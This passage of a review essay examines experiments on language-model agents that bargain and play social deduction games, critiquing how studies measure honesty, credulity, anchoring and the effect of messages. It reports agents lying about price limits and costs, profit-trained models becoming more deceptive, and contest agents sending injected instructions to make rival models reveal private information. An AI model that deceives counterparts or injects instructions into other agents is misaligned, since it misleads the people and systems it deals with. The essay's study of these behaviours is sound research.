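Agents that knew both limits tended to mislead. In this position, the two Claude models averaged between 1.01 and 1.09 for honesty, and the two GPT models scored slightly higher. The agents they bargained with were mildly trusting, generally scoring 2 or more for credulity. When neither side knew the other's limit, the Claude and GPT models were more suspicious, with credulity scores between 1.44 and 1.81.

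The paper concludes that the uninformed side took more of the surplus, even though an informed liar facing a trusting opponent should do well. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus even without lying, because a buyer who knows the seller's minimum can offer slightly more than that and wait. The paper is not entirely consistent, however. One passage attributes the uneven prices to concessions by trusting, uninformed agents, which would mean that the informed side gained, but the conclusion states plainly that the informed side's lies failed to move the price.

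In one trial, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained over a six-pack of bottled water. The buyer's limit was $4.88 and the seller's minimum was $3.03, and only the buyer knew both figures.

| Round | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $4.75 | $4.13 |
| 2 | $3.80 | $4.40 | $4.10 |
| 3 | $4.10 | $4.10 | $4.10 |

In round 2, the buyer claimed that most stores sold the water for well under $4, although its only outside option was to pay $4.88. The seller had lowered its price by $0.35 before reading this claim and lowered it by $0.30 afterwards, so the lie didn't visibly speed up the seller's concessions. At $4.10, the seller gained $1.07 and the buyer $0.78, so the uninformed seller got 58% of the surplus.

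The opening prices account for this result. The seller guessed high and opened only $0.13 below the buyer's limit. The buyer knew the seller's minimum but opened $0.47 above it. Both then conceded at about the same pace and met near the midpoint of their opening prices. If the buyer had opened at $3.10 and the two had again met halfway, the price would have been about $3.93 and the buyer would have gained slightly more than the seller.

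Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first price proposed pulls the final price towards it. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side's opening price escapes scrutiny because it doesn't rest on any claim. That doesn't quite fit this trial, in which the seller said its overhead costs made $3.50 too low. The buyer raised its offer even though it knew the seller could accept $3.03, so the claim could not have fooled it. A habit of meeting halfway explains the trial better than gullibility does, though the trial is a single example that the researchers picked to illustrate something else.

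The researchers also compared each model's honesty with its average payoff. Honesty varied from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for three of the others, while payoffs were almost identical. But this comparison could not have shown whether lying raises an agent's payoff, because each model played against itself. Whatever one copy gained by lying, the other lost, so the average payoff depended only on how often the two made a deal.

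### What the judge could and could not see

The judge saw the true limits, so it could catch lies about numbers. In one trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread. Its real minimum was $1.32, and it scored 0 for honesty. Other claims are harder to classify. The same seller said $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, which the researchers count as misrepresenting its cost. But the prompt specified only what the seller could get in the outside market, not what the flour cost, so the seller was making up a cost rather than misstating one it had been given.

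The honesty scale also mixes truthfulness with generosity, since an agent can score 4 only by working against its own interest. In a trial over bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller stated its true minimum of $1.20 and later said that it couldn't quite accept $1.40. The judge gave it a 3. The buyer had just offered $1.40, but after reading that the seller could go as low as $1.20, it raised its offer to $1.55. The true and valuable disclosure seems to have had no more effect than the lie about the water.

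GPT-5.2 was also one of the five contestants, so it judged its own transcripts and its competitors'. A more serious problem is that its credulity scores depend on how an agent sounds and don't show whether a different claim would have changed the agent's next offer, which is the test of influence from section 1.

A deal was also possible in every trial, because the researchers drew the seller's minimum from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's limit from the upper half. For the loaf of bread, the halves met at about $2.35, a price that would have suited every possible pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply. In section 3, the keen buyer had a reason to be honest because it feared that the seller would give up. This design also removes that reason, because an agent that understood the ranges would know that a deal was possible.

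### Training on profit

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more. In this method, a model plays many times and shifts towards whatever earned a higher reward. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained some models only as buyers and others only as sellers, each against an untrained copy whose limit the trained agent knew. They repeated the training with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO.

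Training made both buyers and sellers much tougher bargainers. Training a buyer moved the average price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. Training a seller moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer paid more on average than the item would have cost in the outside market.

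With tougher sellers, the share of trials that ended in a deal also fell, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. Each lost deal reduced the two sides' combined gains. Another experiment trained a single model to play both roles against itself. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the combined gains fell from 90% to 83% of what was possible, and prices shifted towards the seller.

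Honesty scores also fell, by about 0.35 for trained buyers and by 0.44 to 0.72 for trained sellers. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained sellers became clearly more suspicious, while trained buyers became slightly more credulous.

The researchers conclude that rewarding profit was enough to produce deception. However, some of the drop in honesty scores may be due to the prices rather than the wording. In one comparison over a bag of salt, the untrained seller wrote that it wanted a deal that worked for both sides and asked for $5.50. The model trained to play both roles opened with almost the same pleasantries but asked for $7.00, and the judge's honesty score for the seller fell from 2 to 0. The researchers note that the language stayed bland while the offers changed. Asking a high price is not a lie, and a judge that treats it as one will give a lower honesty score to any model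 trained to bargain hard.

The credulity score has a similar problem. Untrained buyers scored 0.46 higher for credulity when they faced the GRPO-trained seller, although the buyers were the same. The score evidently measures how an exchange went, including how much the buyer conceded, as well as how trusting the buyer is.

A trained buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) told a more obvious lie. It had a budget of $56 but told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, the same kind of claim the bicycle buyer makes in section 1. The seller, whose cost was $23.24, had just asked for $35 but accepted $30. The lie seems to have worked, but an offer of $30 without the lie might have worked equally well, because the seller's private reasoning mentioned only that $30 was above its cost and left a reasonable margin.

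### Opening offers as anchors

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested anchoring more directly by having pairs of models bargain over 161 items from classified advertisements. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows the seller's average result on a scale where 1 is the seller's target price and 0 is a minimum they assumed for scoring.

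| Model playing both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Opening high helped every seller, and warning the buyer removed only part of the benefit. In one negotiation over an apartment, GPT-4o as seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. Told to open high, it started at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. Buyers often reported more satisfaction when the seller had opened high, even though they had done worse. This happened in 32 of 50 sampled cases with GPT-4o on both sides, perhaps because the buyer had talked the seller down from a higher price.

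Models that reason at length before answering resisted the high opening price better, but not always. As a buyer, Qwen2.5 lost 0.41 points to the high opening, while QwQ, a reasoning model built on it, lost 0.26. QwQ lost nothing on average when the researchers warned it. OpenAI's o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when it was warned. The instruction to open high may have made sellers tougher throughout the negotiation, so a cleaner test would have fixed the opening price and left the rest of the prompt alone.

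Other experiments suggest that the first offer affects the final deal. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that final contracts followed the opening terms more closely when the buyer opened than when the seller did.

The order of offers can matter more than better information. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten newer models bargain over a single good and varied what each side knew. In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse. When each agent knew the other's limit, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they responded. This is close to what theory predicts, because a responder does better by accepting a tiny gain than by refusing and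 getting nothing.

With six messages, the same sellers took 75% when they started and 33% when they responded, so the chance to make counteroffers weakened the advantage of starting. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact information to only one side, an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent. The Edinburgh agents named their prices simultaneously, so neither could gain by moving first. Both experiments show that knowing the other side's limit helps an agent little unless it uses that knowledge to set a demanding price.

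### The Yale tournament

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run at Yale. Five models played one another and themselves in both roles, making 25 pairings. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations in total. In 400 of the listings, a deal could benefit both sides. In the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's limit, so one side would lose from any deal.

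The software had separate commands for making a binding offer and for sending a message. The seller posted an opening price, and then the buyer and seller took turns for at most ten rounds.

The table gives each model's averages against all five opponents, counting only cases where a deal could benefit both sides. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the model's result as buyer and the second is its result as seller. The last column shows the share of its remaining room to concede that a model gave up per round.

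| Model | Share of surplus | Deals reached | Seller's opening price ÷ minimum | Conceded per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47%, 77% | 98%, 96% | 3.04 | 47%, 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 73% | 97%, 92% | 2.06 | 51%, 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34%, 58% | 94%, 95% | 2.07 | 53%, 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35%, 50% | 94%, 92% | 1.97 | 52%, 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24%, 58% | 86%, 95% | 2.14 | 67%, 54% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and also reached the most deals, so its hard bargaining didn't prevent deals. As a seller, it opened very high and then came down quickly. With a minimum of $100, it typically opened at $304 and dropped to about $192 in its first concession, while GPT-4.1 opened at $207 and dropped to about $151. Coming down in steps also let o3 charge different buyers different prices. It took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% from a copy of itself.

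A seller's share of the surplus depends on more than its opening price. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 opened at nearly the same multiple of their minimum price, but Gemini took 73% of the surplus and GPT-4.1 took 58%. Gemini conceded more slowly and negotiated for about one round longer, but it also reached the fewest deals as a seller.

The best and worst buyers differ in how quickly they concede. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up two thirds of its remaining room in each round and ended up with the smallest share. Its first counteroffer cut the seller's price by 37% on average, slightly more than GPT-4.1's or DeepSeek-V3's did, so its opening was not unusually soft. It also reached the fewest deals of any buyer, despite conceding quickly.

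These patterns come from five models that also differ in other ways. The prompt advised every agent to open aggressively and make ever smaller concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each model followed this advice. Sellers also had the advantage of naming the first price, and their minimum was always at least 10% below the item's historical low, so even a bargain price left them with a profit. Still, DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with its own copy, which suggests that naming the first price helps only sellers that make use of it.

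The 200 hopeless listings test whether an agent can walk away, which the Edinburgh experiment did not test. Most could, but o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases and got Gemini 2.5 Flash to do so in 9.5%. This never happened when o3 played itself. A seller knows its own minimum, so a lie about the buyer's limit cannot fully explain such a sale. The seller may have given in to pressure or lost track of its instructions.

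The tournament therefore provides much evidence about the agents' offers but very little about their messages, because Bergemann and colleagues did not score the messages for honesty or run negotiations without them. The offers are enough to describe how the strong and weak models differed, but o3's messages may still have made its high prices more persuasive, or they may have added nothing.

### Two kinds of training, with opposite effects

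Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The table covers negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a deal could benefit both sides. Each cell gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, then the trained model's share of the surplus in those deals.

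| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22% | 86%, 41% | 70%, 20% |
| 8B seller | 80%, 33% | 70%, 61% | 78%, 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23% | 72%, 45% | 96%, 22% |
| 14B seller | 97%, 39% | 49%, 58% | 99%, 40% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms, which usually meant they closed fewer deals. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives a model's average share of the available surplus. The 8B seller's share rose from 26% to 43%, but the 14B seller lost so many deals that its share fell from 38% to 29%. The gains also carried over to o3-mini, an opponent the models had not trained against.

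Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which gave an agent no credit for surplus whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a losing deal. They argue that this taught the models to close deals at any price. That explanation fits the 14B seller but not the 8B buyer, which reached fewer and worse deals after reinforcement learning. In most cases, the final model was within two percentage points of the untrained one, so a fault in the training may have erased the first stage.

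The Edinburgh researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and gave it no reward when talks failed, yet their models became far tougher. Their opponent was an untrained copy of the same small model, which was probably much easier to win concessions from than GPT-4.1. Their reward depended only on the surplus, whereas the Yale reward included points for using the software correctly. Training on profit therefore doesn't have one predictable effect on a bargaining agent.

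Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* that reinforcement learning can also work against strong opponents. They trained sellers of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. A seller's reward was its own score for the contract, from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there was no deal. When every size used the same training settings, the smallest model gained almost nothing and the largest gained 0.078. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model, helped every size in early comparisons. A disappointing result like Yale's may therefore come from the settings rather than the method.

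The larger sellers in this experiment also learned to anchor. Before training, sellers proposed specific terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, the 12-billion-parameter model did so in 77% and the 31-billion-parameter model in nearly all. Their opening terms would have earned them about 0.75 if accepted at once, and the final deals were worth about 0.13 less. Tabacof and Joglekar say they cannot tell whether these openings caused the sellers' gains.

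## Bargaining experiments that take the words away

Bergemann and colleagues' tournament did not show whether o3's messages helped it get high prices. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the negotiations without messages, keeping the offers, payoffs and each side's private information the same. If the agents reach the same deals, the messages made no difference on average, whether they were honest or deceitful. Because the test compares deals, it doesn't require a judge to score the transcripts.

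If the deals do change, the reason may still be unclear. Suppose a buyer offers $1,400 and writes, "I can only sell about 40 units, and other suppliers charge $35 each." The seller may learn something about demand from this message. The message may also pull the seller's next price towards $35, even if the seller doesn't believe it. Or it may clarify that $1,400 is the total and not the price per unit, which helps two error-prone programs follow the protocol. Deleting the text removes all these effects, though the remaining offers can still convey information and anchor prices.

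### A supply contract with and without messages

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports a large test of this kind. A buyer negotiates with a supplier for goods that cost $30 each to make and sell for $60 in shops. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the supplier considers the two equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for at most ten rounds. The best order equals average demand and gives the two sides a joint profit of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low.

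Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with their own copies 240 times with messages and 240 times without.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the possible joint profit | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Rounds needed to agree | 2.98 | 3.15 |
| Buyer's share of the profit | 53.5% | 54.8% |

Removing the words raised the share of failed negotiations from 1.1% to 3.6%, and these extra failures account for nearly all of the lost profit. When the agents reached a deal, they captured about 96% of the possible profit with or without words. This fits section 5's prediction of modest gains from talk. In the researchers' benchmark equilibrium, the two sides always agree within two rounds using only their offers. The words therefore seem to have made up for the agents' mistakes.

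The strongest models made few mistakes to begin with. Each provider's flagship reached a deal every time, with or without words, and the flagships' share of the possible profit fell only from 98.9% with words to 98.3% without them. For the weakest model from each provider, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 96.8% to 90.6%.

This pattern suggests that the words mostly helped weaker models follow the protocol. In four contracts, for example, GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit in the field for the total payment, and a sentence beside the number can clear up such a mistake. Writing the message probably did not help a model reason before making its offer, because the response format put the quantity and payment before the message. A model could still have drawn on earlier messages in later rounds.

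The researchers say they kept everything else the same, but they print the prompts only for the version with messages, so readers cannot check whether the agents in the version without messages still wrote private notes on their reasoning. The researchers also did not test dummy text in place of the messages, a check that Lorè and colleagues ran, so any text at all might have helped.

### What the offers already revealed

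The buyers' messages did contain information. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified about half of a typical buyer's messages as truthfully stating or implying the level of demand. Most of the others avoided the subject. Buyers with high demand, who had a reason to hide it, pretended to have low demand in only 4% of their messages.

However, the supplier could often learn the same thing from the numbers. Buyers who made the opening offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. The messages were informative but largely redundant, as in Lowe and colleagues' experiment with small neural networks.

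Words could add more information when the supplier opened, because suppliers proposed about 60 units, halfway between the two levels of demand. Removing the words lowered the share of possible profit by 3.2 percentage points in those negotiations and by 2.0 points when the buyer opened. This difference would be expected if the words carried useful information about demand, but it is small. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal showed the opposite pattern, falling slightly more when the buyer opened.

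### Shifts that differ by provider

The buyer's average share of the profit hardly changed because shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Each cell in the table gives the result with messages, then without.

| Model | Buyer's share of the profit | Share of the possible profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8%, 64.1% | 84.6%, 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9%, 51.3% | 94.0%, 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9%, 40.5% | 98.2%, 97.0% |
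| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3%, 41.7% | 98.7%, 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4%, 45.9% | 99.1%, 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9%, 50.2% | 99.8%, 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7%, 50.0% | 89.8%, 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8%, 60.2% | 96.1%, 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4%, 91.0% | 98.7%, 97.9% |

The researchers found that removing the words shifted the buyer's share by a statistically detectable amount in four models. The change favoured buyers in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and sellers in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that the message channel's effect on the division of profit differs between providers.

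The largest shift, GPT-4o-mini's, is weak evidence for this because the model also divided the profit differently after other changes. Its buyer's share rose from 40% to 67% when the researchers doubled the retail price and, in another test, from 20% to 45% when they deleted all mention of the cost of delay. The GPT-5-mini buyer's share also rose with the retail price, from 42% to 50%, but barely changed in the delay test. The Gemini models shifted less. With nine models tested, a result like Gemini 3 Pro's (p = 0.033) could easily arise by chance.

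The abstract also overstates how stable the differences between providers are. With messages, buyers got the smallest share in OpenAI's models, more in Google's and the most in Alibaba's Qwen models. The abstract says this order persisted when the researchers restricted communication. Without messages, buyers still got the most in Qwen models, but their share averaged 52% across the three OpenAI models and 46% across the three Google models, which reverses the order of those two providers. The original order holds only among the flagship models.

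The rate at which delay shrank each side's payoff mattered far more than the words. Each prompt stated this rate for both sides. The buyer's average share was 40% when the buyer's payoff shrank much faster than the seller's, and 71% when the seller's shrank much faster. A company that uses such agents would therefore have more to gain from adjusting these rates than from switching messages on or off, at least if the other side knows the rates, as it did here.

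Each model played only against itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persuasive model can use words to exploit a different one. The experiment also removed both sides' messages at once, so it can't separate the effect of sending messages from the effect of receiving them.

### Muting only one side

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of listening. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a language model haggles over a price with a simulated counterpart. At the start, the simulator gives the counterpart a price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Formulas then determine when the counterpart accepts, walks away or makes a new offer.

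The simulator fixes the counterpart's move first, and GPT-5.2 then writes the message that goes with it. The simulator also gives GPT-5.2 a mood and a posture to express, such as positive and ready to concede. Because the move is already fixed, the message can affect the outcome only through the tested model's reaction.

Some counterparts expressed moods and postures that reflected their stance. Others used the same pricing formulas but sent only neutral messages. Expressive messages should have helped the tested model. A conciliatory counterpart makes larger concessions, so a shrewd bargainer would hold out for a better price after hearing friendly words.

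All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus when bargaining with expressive counterparts. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think the models conceded too much in response to warm messages and coped badly with pressure.

The agreement among the 13 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all faced the same simulated negotiations. If the negotiations with expressive counterparts were slightly harder by chance, every model would have done worse in them. When eleven models were later retested using price histories of real Amazon products, the loss shrank for all eleven, typically by 4 points, which is most or all of the original loss for many of them. The researchers suggest that a familiar reference price made the models less sensitive to tone. This is plausible, and it implies that the effect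 may be small in markets where both sides know what a product usually costs.

The messages also did little to help the models understand their counterparts. In every round, each model estimated its counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. Among the leading models, these estimates were no better after ten rounds than at the start, and some got worse, even though every round brought a new price and message. The largest part of the error was in estimating stance, although stance was the one thing the expressive messages could reveal.

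Better information helped only if it was precise. Zhang and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal strategy for their simulator and measured how far each model fell short of it. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits closed 1% of the gap, while giving it the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance closed the gap completely. An honest and believable statement of the limit would therefore have helped a lot, but a bargainer has good reason not to make one. For GPT-4o-mini, even the exact facts closed only about 2% of the gap, because it could not use them effectively.

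In a further test, the researchers removed all of the counterpart's text for Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini. These models did at least as well without it against five of the six kinds of counterpart. The text seemed to help only against the sixth, whose messages were neutral by design. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the words were the only informative signal there, but GPT-5.2 had only neutral moods to express. The version without text included only 40 negotiations per kind, so this exception may be due to chance.

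TERMS-Bench cannot show whether an agent can get a better price through argument, because the counterpart's formulas respond only to the agent's offers. Its results show only how the agent responds to the counterpart's tone.

### People and small models selling a house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In one version they negotiated in free text, and in the other they could exchange only numbers. Each model negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself, and the human results came from an earlier experiment.

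| | Median price with text | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

The two formats never differed by more than $500 in price. With text, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of cases, but its median price was $300 higher than without text, where it could not invent one. Negotiations took slightly longer with text for people and for every model, but in the supply contract they were slightly shorter with text.

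These medians are a weak test. Two of the models settled at the seller's minimum in both versions, so words could not have lowered their prices any further. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the talks failed, which is what the words changed most in the supply contract. The price spreads are not a reliable test either, because the paper gives different spreads for buyers and sellers in what should be the same deals.

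Facts in the prompt had a much larger effect than the freedom to talk. In related negotiations, the researchers gave one side an advantage, such as other houses to choose from, and either included or left out a description of the house and the prices of three nearby sales. When the buyer had the advantage, o4-mini's median price was $235,000 with these details and $225,000 without them. Two of the three nearby houses had sold for more than $233,000, so the models may have anchored on those prices. The same facts could presumably have a similar effect if one agent messaged them to another, but the experiment did not test this.

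### Warm and dominant agents

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology seems to show that words matter much more. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues invited people around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent in three situations: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

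The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each entrant's instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and also measured dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often and left a better impression on their opponents. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. Walsh reports that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to reach no deal.

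Part of this pattern could arise even if warm agents never accepted worse terms. Suppose a cold agent closes six deals worth 5 points each. A warm agent closes the same six on the same terms, plus two difficult ones worth 2 points each. The warm agent earns 34 points to the cold agent's 30, but averages 4.25 points per deal instead of 5. Comparing only completed deals can therefore make warmth seem to reduce an agent's earnings when it doesn't.

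It is also unclear whether tone caused any of the differences. A person who tells an agent to be warm may also tell it to make concessions and accept reasonable offers, while one who wants a dominant agent may tell it to open high and refuse to concede. The statistical analysis included only warmth and dominance, so its estimates for those traits include the effects of any offers that went along with them. The researchers could have isolated tone by fixing each agent's offers and having a model rewrite only the accompanying sentences in a warm or cold style.

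TERMS-Bench comes closer to such a test because its expressive and neutral counterparts used the same pricing formulas. Its results give some reason to think that tone has an independent effect, but of a few percentage points at most. The supply contract results also suggest that words of some kind can help weaker models avoid a breakdown.

The choice of model may have made tone look more important than it usually is. GPT-4o-mini, which ran every agent in the competition, was also the model whose bargaining changed most when the supply-contract researchers removed the words. In TERMS-Bench, it reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible, compared with more than 90% for each of the other 12 models. When agents almost never break off talks, warmth can prevent few breakdowns. Tone might still affect the terms that stronger models agree to, but a competition among copies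 of GPT-4o-mini cannot show whether it does.

The agent that won the competition overall wrote out its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before it made offers. Writing out a plan like this can improve an agent's bargaining without influencing the opponent. If an agent does this planning in its messages, removing them would also remove the benefit, and an experimenter might then mistake the effect of better planning for persuasion.

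Some entrants wrote messages meant to disrupt the opposing model, for example by getting it to treat the message as an instruction and disclose its private information. One such agent was among the most successful at claiming value. These messages exploit a weakness in how language models process text. They are neither information nor persuasion, because they don't give the other side a reason to change its offer. A developer might be able to fix the weakness without changing how the agent bargains. If an experiment includes such agents, removing messages also stops these attacks, so the resulting change in prices will overstate how much ordinary talk matters.

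## Group games in which language models persuade one another

A buyer and a seller can persuade only each other. In a larger group, a speaker can also persuade a third agent whose vote or support decides the outcome. Messages can therefore change the outcome in more ways, but their effects are harder to isolate because every agent hears several others at once.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combined a language model with a planner that chose its moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

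That score doesn't show whether Cicero won through its messages or its moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and analysed the messages alongside the moves. Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them, so the researchers attributed its wins to strategy. A follow-up, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), looked for lies between human players by calculating what each proposed deal was worth. This method was more precise than asking a language model, which flagged many true messages as deceptive.

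### Vague talk among hidden impostors

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The one to three impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote. The group ejects whoever gets the most votes and learns whether that player was an impostor. Every player ran on Llama 3.2, a model from 2024.

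Google's Gemini then sorted the statements by how they might mislead.

| Label | Example | Share of statements labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Claiming to have been in one room after killing someone in another | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Mentioning finished tasks but not the killing nearby | 0.7% |
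| Missing or unclear | A cut-off sentence | 6.0% |

Outright lies were rare by this count, but the published categories include no label for an honest statement, and the paper also reports these labels for crewmates. A crewmate who saw nothing could truthfully say the first sentence in the table. The 91% may therefore show how vaguely Llama 3.2 talks rather than how often it deceives. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but a coder who labeled every statement equivocation would have agreed with Gemini about 91% of the time.

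Milkowski and Weninger also had Gemini classify each statement by purpose. It labelled about 98% as directives, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Factual claims, including accusations and denials, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. If these labels are right, lies were rare partly because the agents made so few factual claims, and crewmates had almost no testimony to help them identify an impostor.

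These labels are unreliable, though. When Gemini classified the same statements three times, it gave only 41% of them the same label each time. If every run had labeled 98% of the statements as directives, all three labels would have matched for at least 94% of them, so at least one run must have found far fewer directives.

The paper reports that agents equivocated more under social pressure, based on a correlation of 0.57 between ejections and equivocation across games. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds several statements per survivor, so games with more ejections would contain more equivocation even if the agents equivocated at the same rate throughout.

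None of the deception labels predicted who won. Equivocation made up 93.4% of the deceptive statements in games that the crew won and 90.5% in games that it lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The crew won somewhat more often in games with a higher share of directives, but that finding depends on the unreliable labels. Crews that met more often or talked longer did not win more often, but crews that ejected more players did, partly because ejecting the only impostor wins the game.

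The analysis compares whole games, so it cannot show whether any statement changed a vote. An experimenter could test this by swapping the impostor's words for unrelated text, replaying the meeting, and seeing whom the group ejects.

In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), GPT-5 deceived more when the prompt explicitly allowed it, but it did not win more often. The density of deception in its messages rose from 0.64 to 0.78 on the researchers' measure.

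### Deception among agents with the same goal

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources for a settlement and talk freely, with no prompt mentioning deception or strategy. Some groups had aligned goals, some had competing goals and some had a mixture. The researchers classified 28.65% of messages as deceptive in the aligned groups, more than in the competitive groups (21.65%) or the mixed ones (19.31%).

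Agents that want the same thing can appear to deceive one another more than rivals do, depending on what counts as deception. Under the definition in section 1, a message is manipulative only if the sender means it to mislead the receiver for the sender's own gain. An agent with the same goals as its listeners has little to gain from their mistakes. A broader definition, covering any statement that is false or that the speaker later contradicts, would also include errors, guesses and changes of mind.

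Much of the deception in the aligned groups seems to be of this more innocent sort. These agents had 4.23 rounds of impulsive deception for every premeditated one, so about four fifths of their deceptive rounds did not begin with a plan to deceive. Competitive agents had 4.01 premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. An aligned agent might still mislead the others on purpose, for example by exaggerating a shortage to make them work harder, but it would do so for the group's benefit.

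Section 1 suggested checking whether agents make false statements more often when they stand to gain from them. Here, competitive agents had more to gain but deceived in a smaller share of their messages. The deception label is therefore weak evidence of manipulation in the narrower sense. Fabrication also became two to seven times as common between early and late rounds, as the settlement ran short of resources. Scarcity may have given agents more reason to lie, or their earlier statements may have gone out of date faster.

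Competitive agents also hoarded more and talked less. Because they talked less, the gap in deception between aligned and competitive agents was larger when measured per opportunity to speak (2.22 standard deviations) than per message (0.65). For example, suppose that over ten rounds an aligned agent speaks in all ten and deceives in three, while a competitive agent speaks in four and deceives in one. Their deception rates are 30% and 25% per message, but 30% and 10% per round.

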